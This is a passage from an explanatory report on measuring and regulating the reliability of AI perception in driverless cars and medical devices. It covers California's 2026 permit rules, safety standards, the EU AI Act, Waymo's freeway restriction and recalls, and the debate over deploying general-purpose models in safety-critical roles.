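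Counting more common events, such as one sensor missing a pedestrian that the other detects, can give an earlier warning. In the rain example, each sensor misses about 50 of every 100,000 pedestrians in this way in good weather. If the detector's count rises to 200 per 100,000 in one district, something there is causing it to fail, and only the lidar is protecting the pedestrians the detector misses. All these counts restart after a software update.

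### What rules and standards require

In April 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announced rules that require manufacturers of driverless vehicles to test with a safety driver, then without one, before applying for commercial deployment. Light vehicles need 50,000 test miles in each phase and heavy vehicles need 500,000, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The manufacturer must also prepare a structured safety case covering hardware, software and operations.

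At one pedestrian per mile, the 100,000 test miles for a light vehicle could show at best that the miss rate is below one in 33,000. That bound is 30 times looser than a budget of one in a million, so most of the support for a claim that the system meets the budget has to come from the rest of the safety case.

A driverless permit covers only particular conditions. CBS News reported that Waymo's permitted area in Southern California was mainly within the Los Angeles city limits until the DMV approved a larger one. Manufacturers also need a permit modification for any of seven kinds of change, including to the days of operation. According to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), each modification brings new mileage and safety-case requirements.

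Three technical standards for vehicles address the content of a safety case more directly. ISO 21448 covers harm from a system that works as designed but isn't good enough for the situation, for example when a detector misses a pedestrian although no part has broken. It requires engineers to reduce the risk from known hazardous situations and to search for unknown ones. ISO/PAS 8800 applies similar reasoning to AI components, including the data used to train and test them. UL 4600 requires a safety case for the whole autonomous product, with monitoring after release, but sets no pass mark for road tests.

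In the European Union, Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Providers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. The article sets no minimum figure or method of measurement.

These obligations do not apply yet. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved their start to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that one aim was to give companies access to the necessary standards before the requirements apply. As adopted in 2024, the Act does not apply Article 15 directly to cars, but requires the EU to take such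 requirements into account in later vehicle rules. The article does apply directly to AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment.

In 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, and its Canadian and British counterparts published guiding principles for machine learning. The principles call for test data that are independent of the training data, represent the intended patients and come with the best available reference answers. They also call for monitoring after deployment. A hospital that gets a new scanner therefore has reason to collect new evidence, even if the software performed well on the old one.

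None of these requirements gives label-free estimates a recognised role in approval. A car maker could include one in a UL 4600 safety case, for instance to justify which districts it labelled first, but would have to defend the assumptions behind the estimate. The FDA's principles allow less use of such estimates, because an estimate made without reference answers can't replace a test that uses them.

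### How Waymo lost its freeway approval

Regulators can narrow an approval as well as expand it. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways but let them continue on city streets. Waymo had already paused freeway driving and repaired its software once that year.

Waymo reported the earlier incidents in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars dealt with closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

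According to the filing, the system may have failed to recognise the construction zone, or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. A reliability estimate for the perception model could be relevant only to the failure to recognise the zone. The filing does not attribute the incidents to overconfidence or report how confident the system was, so the incidents can't be counted as confident errors.

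Waymo's new software recognised construction zones better and gave them higher priority. It also slowed the car when it detected that the car might be in one, a fallback that doesn't require certainty. The company began returning to freeways on 25 June.

The problem came back in the autumn. Rivers reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. One day after three cars entered a closure on US Route 101, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The DMV restricted Waymo's permit on 11 November. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" and cited repeated incidents that earlier fixes had not stopped.

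The restriction covers both commercial service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo also stopped freeway rides in other states but kept testing on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel, in effect returning to the first of California's three stages. Before it lifts the restriction, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events.

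On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, each of which appears to cover its whole fleet. One concerned the closed lanes, and Waymo was still working on the remedy. The other concerned intersections where police or emergency workers direct traffic. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions, but something then briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had already finished the software update for this recall on 6 November.

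A third case shows how hard it can be to confirm that a fix has worked. In December 2025, Waymo recalled software that let cars stop for a school bus and then drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. All the affected cars received an update. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that most of the violations came after the update.

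A company can use the 3/*n* rule to estimate how long it has to wait. If a fault appears about once a week, the fleet needs three weeks without it, at the same mileage, before the company can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate has fallen at all. To show a tenfold fall, it needs 30 such weeks. Even these estimates assume that incidents are independent, and Waymo's were not spread evenly. Seven cars made the same kind of error on one day in May, as might be expected from cars with the same software.

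### Whether to deploy general-purpose models at all

Some critics think general-purpose models are not ready for safety-critical use under any plan. In *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, a report for the policy research organisation New Lines Institute, Carchidi (2026) argues that a model in such use has to be both accurate and consistent, giving the same output for the same input. He finds that even the most capable models are not guaranteed to be either without human supervision. He quotes a US National Academies report that calls the gap between 95% and 99.99999999% reliability "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone".

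Carchidi's main example is a block-stacking puzzle. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in 2024, solved 97.8% of the standard problems but only 23.63% of those that needed at least 20 steps. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program that follows explicit rules, solved all of them. Carchidi recommends $1.5 billion of public investment over five years in research on safety-critical systems that combine learning with explicit rules.

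Current models are far stronger than o1-preview, so its scores are weak evidence of what they can plan. The complaint about consistency is less outdated. In Google DeepMind's test of easy tasks, even the five best models did much worse when every repeated attempt had to be right.

But explicit rules would not remove the pedestrian problem. Fast Downward received an exact description of where every block was. A planner in a car receives whatever the detector reports, and if the detector misses someone, the planner can produce a plan that would be correct only if the road were empty. Moreover, the National Academies' objection is to relying on statistical learning alone. In the example of the new city, the company approaches its budget by adding lidar and excluding heavy rain, not by making the detector 1,000 times better.

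Supporters of deployment can point to Waymo's crash record, which implies about 840 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. If that is roughly right, keeping the cars off the road until they met Carchidi's standard would have caused more injuries than it prevented. This is a strong argument for continuing a service with such a record, but a much weaker one for deploying another company's new detector, which has no such record.

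A good average also doesn't rule out a serious fault in particular conditions. Closed freeway lanes make up a tiny part of Waymo's driving, so its cars could enter them repeatedly without much effect on the overall crash rate. Road workers would still face all of that risk. California restricted Waymo's driving on freeways but not on city streets, which is consistent with both the good overall record and the fault.

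When a developer shows that a model has improved on one measure of reliability, the model may also not have improved on others. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, funded a Stanford project that evaluated more than 500 image models on recognising animals, classifying cancer and identifying land use. The researchers measured accuracy on familiar data, accuracy on slightly different data, detection of very unfamiliar data, calibration and resistance to deliberate tampering. Almost every change to training improved only one of the five. For example, adding edited copies of the training images made models more accurate on slightly different data but did not clearly improve calibration or the detection of unfamiliar inputs.

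The researchers could not measure performance in real use, and they concluded that it might not improve when a measured score does. They therefore advised regulators against using a single technical test of reliability. But starting from a pretrained model was one of the few changes that improved several measures at once, though it slightly lowered accuracy on familiar data. Pretraining raised their combined reliability score by more than 10%, mainly because robustness improved.

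The project predates work on standards for the EU's AI Act, so its models are old. Its results are still a warning that when a supplier reports better calibration in a new version, the car maker has to count again how many pedestrians the model confidently misses before assuming that the number has fallen.
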